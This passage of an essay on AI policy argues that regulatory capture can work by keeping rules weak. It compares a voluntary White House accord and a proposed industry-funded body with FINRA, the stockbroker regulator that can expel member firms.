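The companies' positions also fit the theory poorly. If strict safety rules mainly protected large integrated firms, Meta should want them, yet it opposes any review before release. Anthropic wants strict rules, perhaps partly because it was in the lead, but the rule it proposes would let an agency block Anthropic's next model.

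Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak. The accord is closer to this kind of capture, since a company it covers wrote the first draft, each signer hires its own auditor, and nobody pays a fine for missing a deadline. Google's proposed body carries a similar risk because its budget would come from the industry, and the richest developers would probably contribute the most.

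A regulator funded by industry can still be tough on it. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, yet it fines them and expels some every year. It has this power because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to be a member, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA itself. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, whereas a company that left the White House accord could keep training and releasing models as before.
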